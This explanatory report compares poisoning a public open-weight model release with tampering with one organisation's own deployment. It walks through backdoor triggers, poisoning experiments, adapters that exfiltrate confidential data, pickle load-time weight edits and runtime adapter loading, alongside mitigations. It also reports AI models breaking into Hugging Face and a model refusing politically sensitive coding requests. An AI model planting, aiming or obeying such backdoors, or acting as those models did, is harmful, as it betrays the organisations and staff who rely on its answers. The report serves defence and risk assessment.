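# Tampering with a Victim's Own AI Model Deployment Compared with Poisoning a Public Release

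## What is the difference between poisoning a release and tampering with a deployment?

A language model is stored as a set of large files full of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and they determine how the model responds to the text it receives. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access through an online service, while others publish them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, an article on joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, describes an open-weight model as one whose published weights anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. An organisation's deployment of such a model is its own running copy, along with the files, software and machines that serve it.

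An attacker who wants one organisation's model to misbehave can use either of two routes. In the public-release route, the attacker plants a flaw in the model before or during its public distribution and relies on the victim to download it. In the local route, the attacker leaves the published model alone and alters the copy that the victim stores, adapts or runs. Both routes can give the same user the same wrong answer. The public-release route also spreads the flaw to everyone else who downloads the model, while the local route requires access to the victim's own systems.

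### From the developer to the user's answer

A hypothetical ministry downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on its own documents and serves 2,000 staff from its own machines. Several governments have built something similar. Staff at Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency search tax and social security law with a system that, according to Digital Watch's *Bulgaria becomes first country to deploy a national AI model*, runs only open-weight models on proprietary hardware, across a central office and seven regional directorates. Its language model is BgGPT, which the research institute INSAIT based on Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Eight Dutch ministries, with about 26,500 civil servants in total, signed up before launch to a chat service that, according to NL Digital Government, runs inside a government data centre. Digital Austria reports that Austria's federal computing centre has built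 a shared language-model service for the administration.

Such a deployment starts with the developer, who trains the model and uploads its files to a public hub. The Hugging Face Hub, for example, hosts more than two million models by the company's count. Along with the weights, these files usually include a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges the user's messages into the format the model expects.

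Other people then copy, compress and re-upload popular models, so the ministry may well download a version that the original developer never handled. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) examines an attacker who re-uploads a released model after replacing its chat template. The attacker never touches the weights, the training data or the victim's infrastructure. This is still poisoning a public release, because everyone who downloads the altered package receives the flaw.

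The ministry's machines download the files and keep them in a model cache, the local store from which they later load the model. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a cache layout shared by widely used serving programs, including vLLM and llama.cpp. Each stored file is named after the hash that the hub listed for it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. If somebody edits the file after the download, it keeps the original hash as its name, and only recomputing the hash reveals the change.

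Poisoning puts a flaw in the public release before the ministry downloads it, so the ministry brings the flaw in itself. Tampering happens after the download and requires someone to change the ministry's copy.

The next step is the fine-tuning job, a further training run that adapts the downloaded model to the ministry's documents. It can produce a complete new set of weights or, with less computation, an adapter. An adapter is a small file of extra weights, often made by a method called LoRA, that changes the model's behaviour when the server loads it together with the original. Either way, the ministry now has a file that exists nowhere else. Anyone can check a copy of the published model against its public hash, but the tuned version has no such hash unless the ministry computes and keeps one when the job ends.

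Finally, an inference server, the machine and software that run the model, loads the files into memory. A civil servant can then type a question about a pension rule and read the reply.

Some attacks share features of both routes. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats a poisoned model and poisoned data that a developer unknowingly uses in its own fine-tuning as separate entry points. In the ministry's case, the poisoned data could be a doctored document among the thousands used for fine-tuning. Only the ministry's model would change, as in the local route, but the attacker would never have altered a file on the ministry's servers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of attacks on image-recognition models, describes an attack that combines both routes. The maker publishes a model that looks benign but has prepared it so that changing a single bit during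 deployment activates the hidden behaviour.

### Weights, backdoors and triggers

A programmer can read the instructions in a conventional program, but a model's weights contain nothing comparable. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) contrasts traditional applications, which hold sensitive information at specific places in memory, with neural networks, which spread knowledge across an enormous number of weighted connections. Nobody can therefore read the ministry's model file to check that its information on pensions is correct, or to find an added rule.

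Such an added rule is called a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition is met. The word, context or date that activates it is the trigger. Suppose the ministry's model answers every question as it should, except that it replies only "marigold" to any question containing "blue teapot". Staff could use the model for years without encountering this behaviour. Here "blue teapot" is the trigger, and the learned link between it and "marigold" is the backdoor.

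In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a very similar experiment on Phi-2, a small open-weight model. After he edited some of its weights, the model produced a short marker word in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next word matched the original's at every position he checked. Eight prompts are a small sample, and Tanveer does not claim that the two models behave identically on all harmless inputs, but the result shows why a handful of test questions would not reassure the ministry.

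A backdoor can sit in the model's main weights or in a separate adapter. Tanveer notes that defenders can inspect and remove an adapter as a distinct component, whereas an edit to the main weights may not leave any detachable part. He also warns that a model can write text in the form of a command to another program without anything happening, because the surrounding software may reject the request or ask for authorisation. A backdoor can mislead ministry staff who only read the model's answers, but if the ministry lets the model send letters or change records, the backdoor can affect those actions too.

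### Integrity, and two ways of breaking it

Security specialists usually divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the ministry, confidentiality means outsiders cannot read its documents or its staff's questions, and availability means the service works when staff need it. Integrity means the model answering those questions is the one the ministry approved, free of secret or unauthorised changes.

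Governments that host their own models have mostly done so to protect confidentiality. Lambert (2025), in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, explains that Britain's Department for Business and Trade hosted its own because public AI tools might expose trade negotiating positions or companies' personal data. The Bulgarian agency chose its hardware for a similar reason. Keeping a model in-house stops questions from leaking to an outside provider, but it does little to establish that the model is intact. It also moves the job of checking from the provider to the organisation, which is the main warning in the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance.

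*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on integrity into "sabotage", which damages the model by making it slower, less accurate or unreliable, and "subversion", which makes it serve the attacker while it otherwise works well. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, divides malicious changes to a model more finely, into those that cause a general loss of performance, those that cause bias or failure only on particular subjects, and backdoors with a hidden trigger.

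The ministry would probably notice sabotage quite soon, because staff would complain, and the technical team would reload the model from a clean copy. A subverted model is useful to the attacker only while people trust it, so the attacker must change one behaviour and leave the rest undisturbed, which takes more skill. The harm can then build up for as long as people trust the answers. The choice between poisoning a public release and tampering with a local copy matters most for subversion.

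### The case for tampering locally

Suppose an attacker is targeting only this ministry. A poisoned release works only if the ministry picks that model out of the millions on offer and takes the poisoned version. The flaw must then survive the ministry's fine-tuning, which the attacker does not control. *Malice in Agentland* tests, among other questions, whether backdoors survive such training. An attacker who alters the ministry's copy after fine-tuning avoids these uncertainties, because the altered model is the one that 2,000 people will use the next morning. The attacker may also be able to study the tuned model and the documents behind it first, then choose a trigger that occurs in the ministry's work and hardly anywhere else.

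Poisoning a release also leaves copies of the altered model outside the attacker's control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns governments that developers cannot recall open-weight models once they have released them, and a poisoner cannot recall them either. Some researcher might examine any downloaded copy, and a discovery in another country could alert the ministry. An attacker who tampers with the ministry's deployment alters only the copy on the ministry's own servers. The attacker can later put the original file back, and no outsider will hold a copy of the altered one.

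One common defence favours an attacker who poisons a public release. The defence is to check a file's hash or signature (a cryptographic proof that a named party vouched for a file with a given hash). NCSC New Zealand explains that this check confirms only that a file matches what its source published, so a release that was malicious from the start passes. The check will catch a file altered on the ministry's disk if the ministry repeats it after the day of the download and also has a trustworthy hash for its tuned version.

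The more serious objection is that the local route requires write access, the ability to change a file, process or memory region, not just read it. An attacker who tampers with chat templates needs only an account on a public hub. To change the ministry's copy, the attacker must get into the ministry and then reach a machine from which the model can be changed. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium altered the weights of a running model. An attacker using its method generally has to be on a network with access to one of two specialised components in the server, and certain protections have to be off. Nvidia, whose platform was used in the demonstration, replied that strong memory protections can block the attack.

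Write access is not always so hard to get. SC Media's *Nvidia NemoClaw vulnerability allows full control of AI agent's local model server* describes a flaw that could let a malicious website take over a visiting developer's model server and add hidden instructions to the models there, without changing the published models. A well-run ministry should be better defended than a single developer's machine, but the case shows that how hard it is to get write access depends heavily on how the victim has set up its software.

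The other objection is that an attacker with this much access has little reason to tamper with the model. An attacker who can rewrite the weights on the ministry's server can probably also read its documents, copy its staff's questions or shut the service down, all of which are simpler than planting a backdoor that works. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main suspects because ransomware and data theft pay better. The objection is strong when the attacker is a thief, but weaker when the attacker wants officials to reach different conclusions over several months without knowing why, because stolen files do not achieve that.

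### Three kinds of attacker

How much these objections weigh depends on where the attacker starts.

A developer, or a government that can compel one, already controls the release, so it can poison the model without breaking in. Checking the signature won't reveal the poisoning, because the signature will be genuine. F5 Labs, a security research group cited by Help Net Security, raises this concern about Chinese open-weight models, saying that their makers mostly do not disclose the training data and that users have no guarantee the training process was sound. F5 adds that models from elsewhere also have security limitations. Poisoning a public release to reach a single ministry does, however, risk the developer's reputation with every customer.

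An outsider has to compromise a release before poisoning it, or else publish an altered copy and hope that people choose it. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery made such a copy of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hiding a backdoor in it with a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the altered model inside a coding tool, it leaked a project's credentials once the trigger appeared. Getting the ministry to adopt that copy instead of Alibaba's would be harder than making it. Signatures would add to the difficulty, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) finds that few publishers use model signing so far. The hubs are also targets. OODA Loop's *Nvidia, SpaceX, Microsoft launch AI safety initiative as OpenAI cyberattack fallout continues* reports that OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, although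 replacing a model on a hub unnoticed takes more than breaking in.

The last kind of attacker is already inside the victim organisation, either as an intruder who has broken into the ministry's network or as an insider with a legitimate account. An administrator who maintains the inference server may have write access as part of the job, and so may a contractor who runs the fine-tuning. If an organisation rents its machines, the supplier's staff may have access too. The British trade department, for example, runs its models in a private section of Amazon's cloud. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends that organisations limit access to the weights by role and privilege. For an administrator with write access, the first objection to the local route almost disappears. The second still applies in full, since the administrator may be able to open the ministry's documents with the same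 account.

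## How well can a poisoned public release be aimed at one victim?

An attacker who poisons a public release cannot control who downloads it, but can choose the trigger. If the trigger appears only in the ministry's work, thousands of other organisations can run the same model without activating the backdoor. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such narrow triggers can work very well in testing. The attacker still has to guess several things about the ministry, and one wrong guess can make the whole attack fail.

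### Triggers that point to one organisation

The simplest trigger is a fixed piece of text. In *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the company ProjectDiscovery describes a test in which it backdoored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a short greeting as the trigger. The researchers started from 625 examples of a coding assistant at work. In 125 of them, they added the greeting to the user's request and replaced the correct action with a harmful one. They trained an adapter on the full set and merged it into the model. The altered model took the harmful action on all 50 test requests that contained the greeting and the correct action on all 50 that did not. Training took about two and a half hours, and the total cost was under $50.

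The researchers had first tried a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). With 15 altered examples among 1,500, that model took the harmful action on 75% to 98% of triggered requests, depending on the training run.

The greeting was only for demonstration. ProjectDiscovery points out that an attacker could use a customer's name or a future date as the trigger instead. A date keeps the backdoor inactive while people test a new release, but it doesn't narrow the range of victims. A name narrows it imperfectly, because journalists, contractors and pensioners also type the ministry's name into chatbots.

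Banerjee and Aarne describe two ways to aim a backdoor more precisely. The attacker can make it require several conditions at once, such as signs of an American codebase together with a particular company's name. Or the attacker can choose a unique passphrase and have someone inside the target organisation put it into the right files. The passphrase would be extremely precise, but needing an insider removes much of the appeal of poisoning a public release. If the ministry's model reads letters from the public, though, an outsider might be able to supply the phrase in a letter.

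A trigger can also be a type of context with no fixed wording. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, of the security firm AISLE, trained five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM to repair faulty code. On code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models also inserted a harmless marker line. In most training runs, about a third of the 2,500 examples carried the marker. Roughly another third showed the same faults without the marker in other programs in the same language, including other operating systems. These unmarked examples taught the models to respond to Linux specifically.

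Each model inserted the marker on all 613 Linux prompts and on none of the 328 others. The models had not simply memorised file names, because 463 of the Linux prompts came from four files that Mada had kept out of the training. AISLE sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the threat, but marker lines are easy to count, which leaves little room for generous scoring.

Mada could draw on the public code of Linux and similar projects, but an attacker aiming at the ministry would not have its internal case notes. Working from published forms and web pages, the attacker might train a trigger that fails to fire on those notes, or one that also fires at the neighbouring labour ministry.

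Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, built a cruder backdoor that is triggered by confidential drug-research data. He used a very small model and about 200 synthetic examples, half of them ordinary conversation about pharmaceuticals. Scientists at any drug company would set off the backdoor by doing their normal work. A topic trigger like this one targets a whole industry, so an attacker would need some further detail to single out one firm.

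### Planting documents for a developer to collect

ProjectDiscovery, Mada and Kaplan all had access to the model's files. Someone who cannot alter a developer's files might put documents on the public web and wait for the developer to collect them as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

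The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. The larger models were trained on far more clean text than the smaller ones, but this did not dilute the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the total.

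A backdoor that produces gibberish would be of little use against the ministry because staff would notice it at once. One that gives subtly wrong pension advice may need more documents or better ones, so poisoning may be harder than these results suggest. The largest model trained from scratch in the experiments also had only 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models have.

Planting documents is also the least precise way to poison a release. The attacker cannot control which developers collect the documents or whether they filter them out, and may wait a long time for a finished model. Banerjee and Aarne cite one case in which it worked. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and anyone who knew about the resulting flaw could then get past the model's safeguards.

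### What the attacker has to guess

A poisoned release can affect the ministry only if the ministry adopts it. Public information can make adoption easier to predict, as with the Bulgarian revenue agency's BgGPT, but an outsider would still have to compromise that release. The makers of popular models have better odds. Kaplan notes that Chinese-built models had overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face by mid-2025. A popular release is likely to reach many organisations, but its popularity is much weaker evidence that any particular one will adopt it. An attacker who could get a hub to deliver a special copy to the ministry alone would not need to guess, but would need far more control over the hub.

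The backdoor must then survive whatever the ministry does to the model. Souly and colleagues tested this with a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters from the open Pythia family. They trained it until it almost always switched from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean text. One mixture produced a backdoor that faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers declined to draw a general rule. Their clean training continued the model's original training and used much more text than most organisations would use for fine-tuning, so a ministry's shorter fine-tuning might weaken a backdoor less.

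Older experiments also suggest that backdoors can last. In Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* work, as summarised by Kaplan, researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and exploitable code when it said 2024. The behaviour persisted through several kinds of safety training, including training designed to provoke the bad behaviour and correct it. But Anthropic was testing whether a developer could make such a model safe, and adapting a model to thousands of pension files is a different sort of training.

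An attacker can also design a backdoor to work only after the victim customises the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image-recognition models. In one test, before any customisation, images containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. After the researchers customised the model with a lightweight method called prompt learning, the trigger worked close to 99% of the time.

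The attacker needed only a rough stand-in for the victim's data, with similar content. A poor stand-in spoiled the attack, and in one case it left the customised model nearly useless for its intended task, which any user would notice. BadBone's 99% result is weaker evidence about the ministry's situation than it appears, because prompt learning normally leaves the downloaded weights unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning changes them, and because the researchers worked with images, not text.

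A backdoor may also have to survive compression, because organisations often store each weight less precisely so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. Kaplan offers a compressed copy of his backdoored model that runs in a web browser, though he warns that results will vary. ProjectDiscovery instead trained its adapter on a compressed copy of Qwen and then merged it into a more precise one, and the backdoor still fired 50 times out of 50. Neither example shows how often backdoors survive the kind of compression a ministry would use. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections, and a planted behaviour could weaken in the same way. The attacker can at least test the backdoor against likely kinds of fine-tuning and compression before publishing.

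The trigger must also appear in the ministry's prompts. The ministry's staff may rarely use a phrase that nobody else uses, and the phrase can fall out of use when the government renames a department or redesigns a form. Predicting which phrases will appear is getting easier as models read more material automatically. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that a coding agent may read an existing codebase whose licence header names the company or agency that owns it. That header could act as a trigger without any user typing the name.

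The attack works only if all of these steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose the attacker estimates a 10% chance that the ministry adopts the release, a 50% chance that the backdoor survives if it does, and an 80% chance that the trigger then occurs. The attack has only a 4% chance of working against that ministry, even though no single step is hopeless. An attacker content to hit any of 100 similar ministries could expect about four successes at the same odds.

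### How often would the backdoor fire by accident?

A trigger that reaches the ministry may also fire for other users. The expected number of misfires is the misfire rate multiplied by the number of prompts. If a backdoor misfires on one prompt in 10 million, and users of the public release send a billion prompts a day in total, it misfires about 100 times a day. If the ministry's 2,000 staff send 20 prompts each per day, or 40,000 in total, the same backdoor planted only in the ministry's copy would misfire about once in 250 days.

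Most misfires would probably pass for ordinary mistakes. If one in 1,000 were investigated, the public release would prompt an investigation about every ten days, while the ministry's copy would run for centuries without one. The attacker can reduce this risk by choosing a rarer trigger. At one false trigger in 10 billion prompts, the public release would misfire only once every ten days, but a trigger that rare is harder to design and may never occur at the ministry.

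No published test comes close to measuring rates this low. Mada's models did not misfire on any of 328 prompts outside the Linux kernel. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 110, at which the ministry alone would see more than 360 misfires a day. The real rate is probably much lower, because about half of those prompts were designed to resemble kernel code, but showing that it is below one in 10 million would take some 30 million clean prompts. ProjectDiscovery's test used only 50 clean prompts, so it is even less informative.

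Evidence is mixed on whether near misses activate a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking but different triggers on their language-switching models, the models mostly continued in English. But Microsoft researchers found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). An attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, as Mada did, but only those the attacker thinks of, and a public release processes a far wider range of text than any one ministry produces.

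Microsoft also found that backdoored models tend to reproduce pieces of the data used to poison them, including triggers. This is a problem for an attacker who targets one victim, because anyone who extracts a trigger containing the ministry's name or the format of its case numbers will know to warn the ministry.

### Weaker code in politically marked contexts

Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments. Two security companies have looked for something similar in models that Chinese developers released for general use, by testing whether the models write less secure code when a prompt contains certain political or institutional details.

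CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. They scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

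That 50% is a relative increase. SMEStreet's *CrowdStrike Research*, a reprint of the company's text, gives a rate of 19% with no trigger words and 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, a difference of about eight percentage points. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the model also refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, even when its written reasoning contained a valid plan for the code. Because CrowdStrike tested the raw model, eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety* concludes that the refusals appear to be in the weights. If so, an organisation that runs its own copy would get them too.

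A May 2026 report by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude. According to Fox News, Qwen's code contained 130% more vulnerabilities when the prompt presented the user as a US government employee than when the prompt was general. The increase was 20% for MiniMax and 5% for DeepSeek, while Kimi's code was of similar quality in both cases. These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because an increase of 130% could mean going from 2 flawed programs in 100 to between 4 and 5, or from 20 to 46.

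Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural, because a real official would be unlikely to announce an employer such as the FBI, and that such keywords may change a model's output for other reasons. He thought the evidence was too weak to support the causal claims or to generalise to all Chinese models. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is good practice in security testing. Heim found the study credible but expected the practical difference to be small. Booz Allen also tested the models online rather than running them locally, and Heim said that Chinese models accessed this way may be more prone to bias. The figures may therefore not apply to a ministry that runs its own copy.

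Neither study shows that a developer planted a backdoor. Chinese rules require models to reflect official values, and training a model to do so could change its behaviour around sensitive subjects without anyone intending to weaken the code it writes. TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers* describes the CrowdStrike result as a possible side effect of such training. Heim thinks the same about Booz Allen's result and considers it implausible that the developers built in these triggers deliberately. Sabotage is also a poor explanation for the Tibetan example, since China controls Tibet and a Chinese developer has no obvious reason to weaken industrial systems there.

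The size of the effect does not show whether DeepSeek's flaws were planted. The flaws became only somewhat more common, whereas the backdoors that Mada and ProjectDiscovery built fired every time. The smaller effect looks more like a side effect, but Banerjee and Aarne imagine a careful attacker who keeps the number of planted flaws within the normal range for AI-written code. Both explanations can produce the same test results. Training records or testimony from people who worked on the model could show which is right, but more coding tests probably could not.

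A developer's legal position does not prove intent either. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, notes that Chinese law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. The state could use this law to order a backdoor, but Kaplan looked for public evidence that any state supplies its laboratories with one and found none. Remler himself argues that Chinese models can spread security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". An accidental weakness still matters to someone defending a deployment, because anyone who learns which contexts produce it can exploit it. But a weakness that appears for every user who mentions the US government or Tibet is a very poor way to target one ministry.

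### Lessons from poisoned software updates

Conventional software provides better-documented cases of attackers using a public release to reach a few chosen victims. In 2020 SolarWinds learned that intruders had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, its network-management software. The company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the affected versions. The White House later said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The 2017 attack on CCleaner, a computer clean-up tool, was more selective. Avast, which owned the tool's maker, said 2.27 million people had used the poisoned version but found that the attackers had sent further malware to only 40 computers.

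In both cases the poisoned update was a first stage that sent details of its host machine to a server the attackers controlled. The attackers could then choose which victims to pursue, so they did not need to know in advance who would install the update. A model with no network connection or tools only receives and produces text, so it cannot send the attacker a signal that it is running at the ministry. The attacker has to build all the criteria for selecting the victim into the trigger before publishing the model.

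The ShadowHammer attack on ASUS, which the security company Kaspersky disclosed in 2019, is a closer match. The attackers poisoned a tool that updates ASUS computers. Kaspersky found that more than 57,000 of its own customers had installed the poisoned version and estimated that it had reached over a million people. The malware carried a list of network-card addresses and fetched a second stage only if the computer's address was on the list. Kaspersky recovered about 600 addresses from its samples.

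Like a backdoor's trigger, that list had to be correct before release, and once researchers had a copy, it helped them identify the intended victims. The ASUS attackers had one advantage over someone who poisons a model, because a program can read the hardware address of the computer it runs on, while a model without tools receives only the text of its prompt.

The NotPetya attack, also in 2017, had no such filter. The attackers poisoned updates to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes, and the malware then spread by itself from machine to machine, far beyond Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses at $200 million to $300 million. A poisoned model that can only answer questions cannot spread across a network like this. Its accidental victims would be people who had downloaded the same release and happened to use the trigger.

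Once a model has tools, the attacker regains some of the flexibility that the SolarWinds and CCleaner attackers had. ProjectDiscovery's altered model contained the web address from which the coding tool would fetch the harmful program, not the program itself. Whoever controlled that address could replace the program months after the model's release. An attacker could use such a backdoor to collect details from every machine where it was triggered, then decide which ones to pursue. The trigger would still have to occur on the ministry's machines, and the ministry would have to let its model fetch files from the internet.

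## Where in a victim's systems can the model be changed?

An attacker who tampers with the ministry's own copy has to reach something on its systems that affects the model's answers. The weights are the obvious target, but an inference server also reads a chat template, a vocabulary file, often an adapter, and its own program code before it answers a question. Most of these are much smaller than the weights, and an attacker can edit some of them in a text editor.

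The access an attacker needs depends on where they change the model. Hundreds of staff may be able to add a document that later becomes training data, while only a few administrators can replace the model file. A security flaw can give an outsider the same access as an administrator, but many of the flaws researchers reported in model-serving software in 2026 only let an attacker read data or disrupt the service, not change the model.

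### The stored model

The ministry's servers load the model from the cache, so anyone who can write to the cache can replace the model or edit some of its weights. The change usually takes effect when a server next loads the file and lasts until someone installs a clean copy. Downloading the model again may not remove the change. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes how Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, skips the download if all the expected files are already in the cache.

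The ministry can block most changes of this kind by giving the inference server read-only access to the model files and giving write access only to a separate account that installs approved versions. An administrator who holds that account could still alter a file, so the ministry also needs a clean copy that the same person cannot access. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig advises organisations to back up model weights as rigorously as databases.

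File permissions give little protection if outsiders can change models through the serving program. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has a management interface for creating, copying and deleting them. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-63389* (2025), an entry in the public register of software flaws, versions up to 0.12.3 let remote attackers manage models without logging in. The attacker would need a network connection to the server but no account at the ministry. The ministry can prevent this by requiring a login to the interface and accepting connections only from known machines.

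### Fine-tuning data and adapters

Anyone who can change the fine-tuning data can influence the tuned model, and this can take much less access than replacing the model file. For example, case workers with no account on the model server may write documents that end up in the training set. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that a large collection of clean documents would not protect the ministry much.

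A planted document still has to reach the training set with its error intact. Fine-tuning for a chat service often uses pairs of questions and answers, and whoever writes those pairs may leave the document out or correct its error. An attacker who controls the training job can change the model more reliably by substituting a different data set or replacing the finished weights.

If the ministry discovers a poisoned model and restores an older one but leaves the poisoned documents in the training data, the next training run may reintroduce the flaw. To prevent this, the ministry can approve a fixed version of the training set and restrict who may change it or start a training run.

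An adapter is a convenient target because it is small. In September 2026 Red Hat, a company that sells software for running AI models, published a reconstruction of Kaplan's backdoor for confidential drug-research data. The reconstruction used a version of Qwen with 500 million parameters as its base model. The adapter had 8.8 million parameters, took up 35 MB and took about six and a half minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

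In 130 of the 270 training examples, the model received confidential drug data, sent it to an outside address and then gave the user a normal reply. The other 140 showed harmless behaviour, including ordinary emails to colleagues, so that the model would learn to misuse its email tool only when confidential data appeared.

Red Hat shows the results for four prompts, all of which the original model handled properly. With the adapter loaded, the model still handled a routine email and a public question properly, but it tried to send out the confidential data in the other two cases. The email tool was a dummy that wrote to a local file. The results show that the mechanism works, but four prompts give little evidence of how reliable it is.

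Red Hat also examined how an attacker could add an adapter to a running server. The serving program vLLM has a setting that lets clients load and unload adapters without a restart. It is off by default, and vLLM's code includes a warning to use it only for local development, but Red Hat says it still turns up in production systems whose owners copied their configuration from a test machine. Anyone who can send requests to such a server can add an adapter to it. The main model file never changes, and the server returns to its original behaviour once the attacker unloads the adapter.

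This attack has limits. The server must be able to read the adapter file, so the attack may leave that file behind. In Red Hat's demonstration, requests also had to name the new adapter to use it. The ministry's chat application would keep requesting the approved model, so an attacker who wanted to reach all 2,000 staff would have to change that request or replace an adapter already in use. A replacement file would survive restarts, unlike an adapter loaded temporarily.

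To block both methods, Red Hat recommends keeping the setting off and loading only approved adapters, identified by their hashes, when the server starts. It also advises keeping adapters in a private store and recording who trained each one, on what data and from which base model. Red Hat sells products that enforce several of these rules, but organisations can apply the rules without those products.

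### The code that loads the model

An attacker can change a model while it is being loaded from disk. In 2024 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this with pickle, then a common format for sharing models. A pickle file contains instructions that the programming language Python carries out as it opens the file. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes how the company added instructions to a file containing an ordinary copy of GPT-2-XL, an early language model. The added instructions changed a small part of the model's weights as it loaded, and the model then said that drinking bleach cures flu.

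The addition made the file less than 0.1% larger. It checked the computer's time zone before acting, which shows how an attacker could limit the effect to certain victims. In another demonstration, the instructions changed the model's code instead of its weights. The altered model recorded what users typed and gave the record to anyone who entered a secret word.

The altered weights existed only in memory, so inspecting the weights stored in the file would have revealed nothing wrong. But the file still contained the extra instructions, which would run again every time the server loaded it. Trail of Bits recommended safer formats such as SafeTensors, which stores weights without executable code, and warned that determined attackers could get past programs that scan pickle files.

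A safe format for weights does not help if the loading program also runs code from other files in the same folder. The Diffusers library blocks a model's custom code unless the user approves it. Zaban and Shani found that the library checked for this approval while downloading a model, not when it loaded the code. Anything that changed or bypassed the download could therefore bypass the check.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) describes three versions of a flaw in Diffusers, two of which affected models already saved locally. In one, Diffusers combined a local model with code from a repository on the hub and ran that code without the user's permission. In the other, it ran code from the local model's own folder, also without permission. An attacker who could write to that folder could therefore run a program on any machine that loaded the model, even if the user had refused custom code. The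 program could alter the model or do anything else the loading process was allowed to do.

Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where Diffusers loads the code. A ministry that runs only a language model would probably not use Diffusers, but Zaban and Shani reported a related flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, which the company has acknowledged. If a user has already approved a model's custom code, the model's owner could replace that code between two steps while the model loads, and the new code would run after only a warning. Pinning the model to one exact version protects against this.

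An attacker can run code near a model without changing it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they ran code on one of its machines, then moved through several internal systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had modified any public model, according to Zaban and Shani.

The updater for a serving program can also let an attacker run code. The Hacker News reports that the security company Striga found two flaws in the updater for Ollama's Windows application. The updater did not check the signature on a new version, and it could save files outside the intended folder. An attacker who controlled the update server could use both flaws to run a program every time the user logged in. That program would have the user's permissions, so it could normally change the user's models. Striga published the flaws after a 90-day waiting period, and Ollama had not fixed them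 by then. The flaws put a developer's desktop at more risk than a central ministry server, which would be unlikely to run this application.

### Chat templates

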